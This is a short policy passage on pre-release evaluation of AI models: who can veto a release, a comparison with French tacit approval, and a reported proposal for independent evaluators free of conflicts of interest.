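Details can decide whether a rule has any force. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework under which a government centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In France, a worship association is also approved if the prefect does not object in time, but a late answer about a dangerous model could do far more damage than a late answer about an association.

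The French idea could still be useful inside a regulatory system, as a rule about who may veto model releases. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a federal law under which developers would hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient. Such a law could also limit evaluators with power over releases to testing models and minor connected activities. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic uses as an evaluator, would not qualify. Nor would Goodfire, which sells interpretability software and which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. This rule would stop evaluators from seeking other business from the companies whose models they could block.
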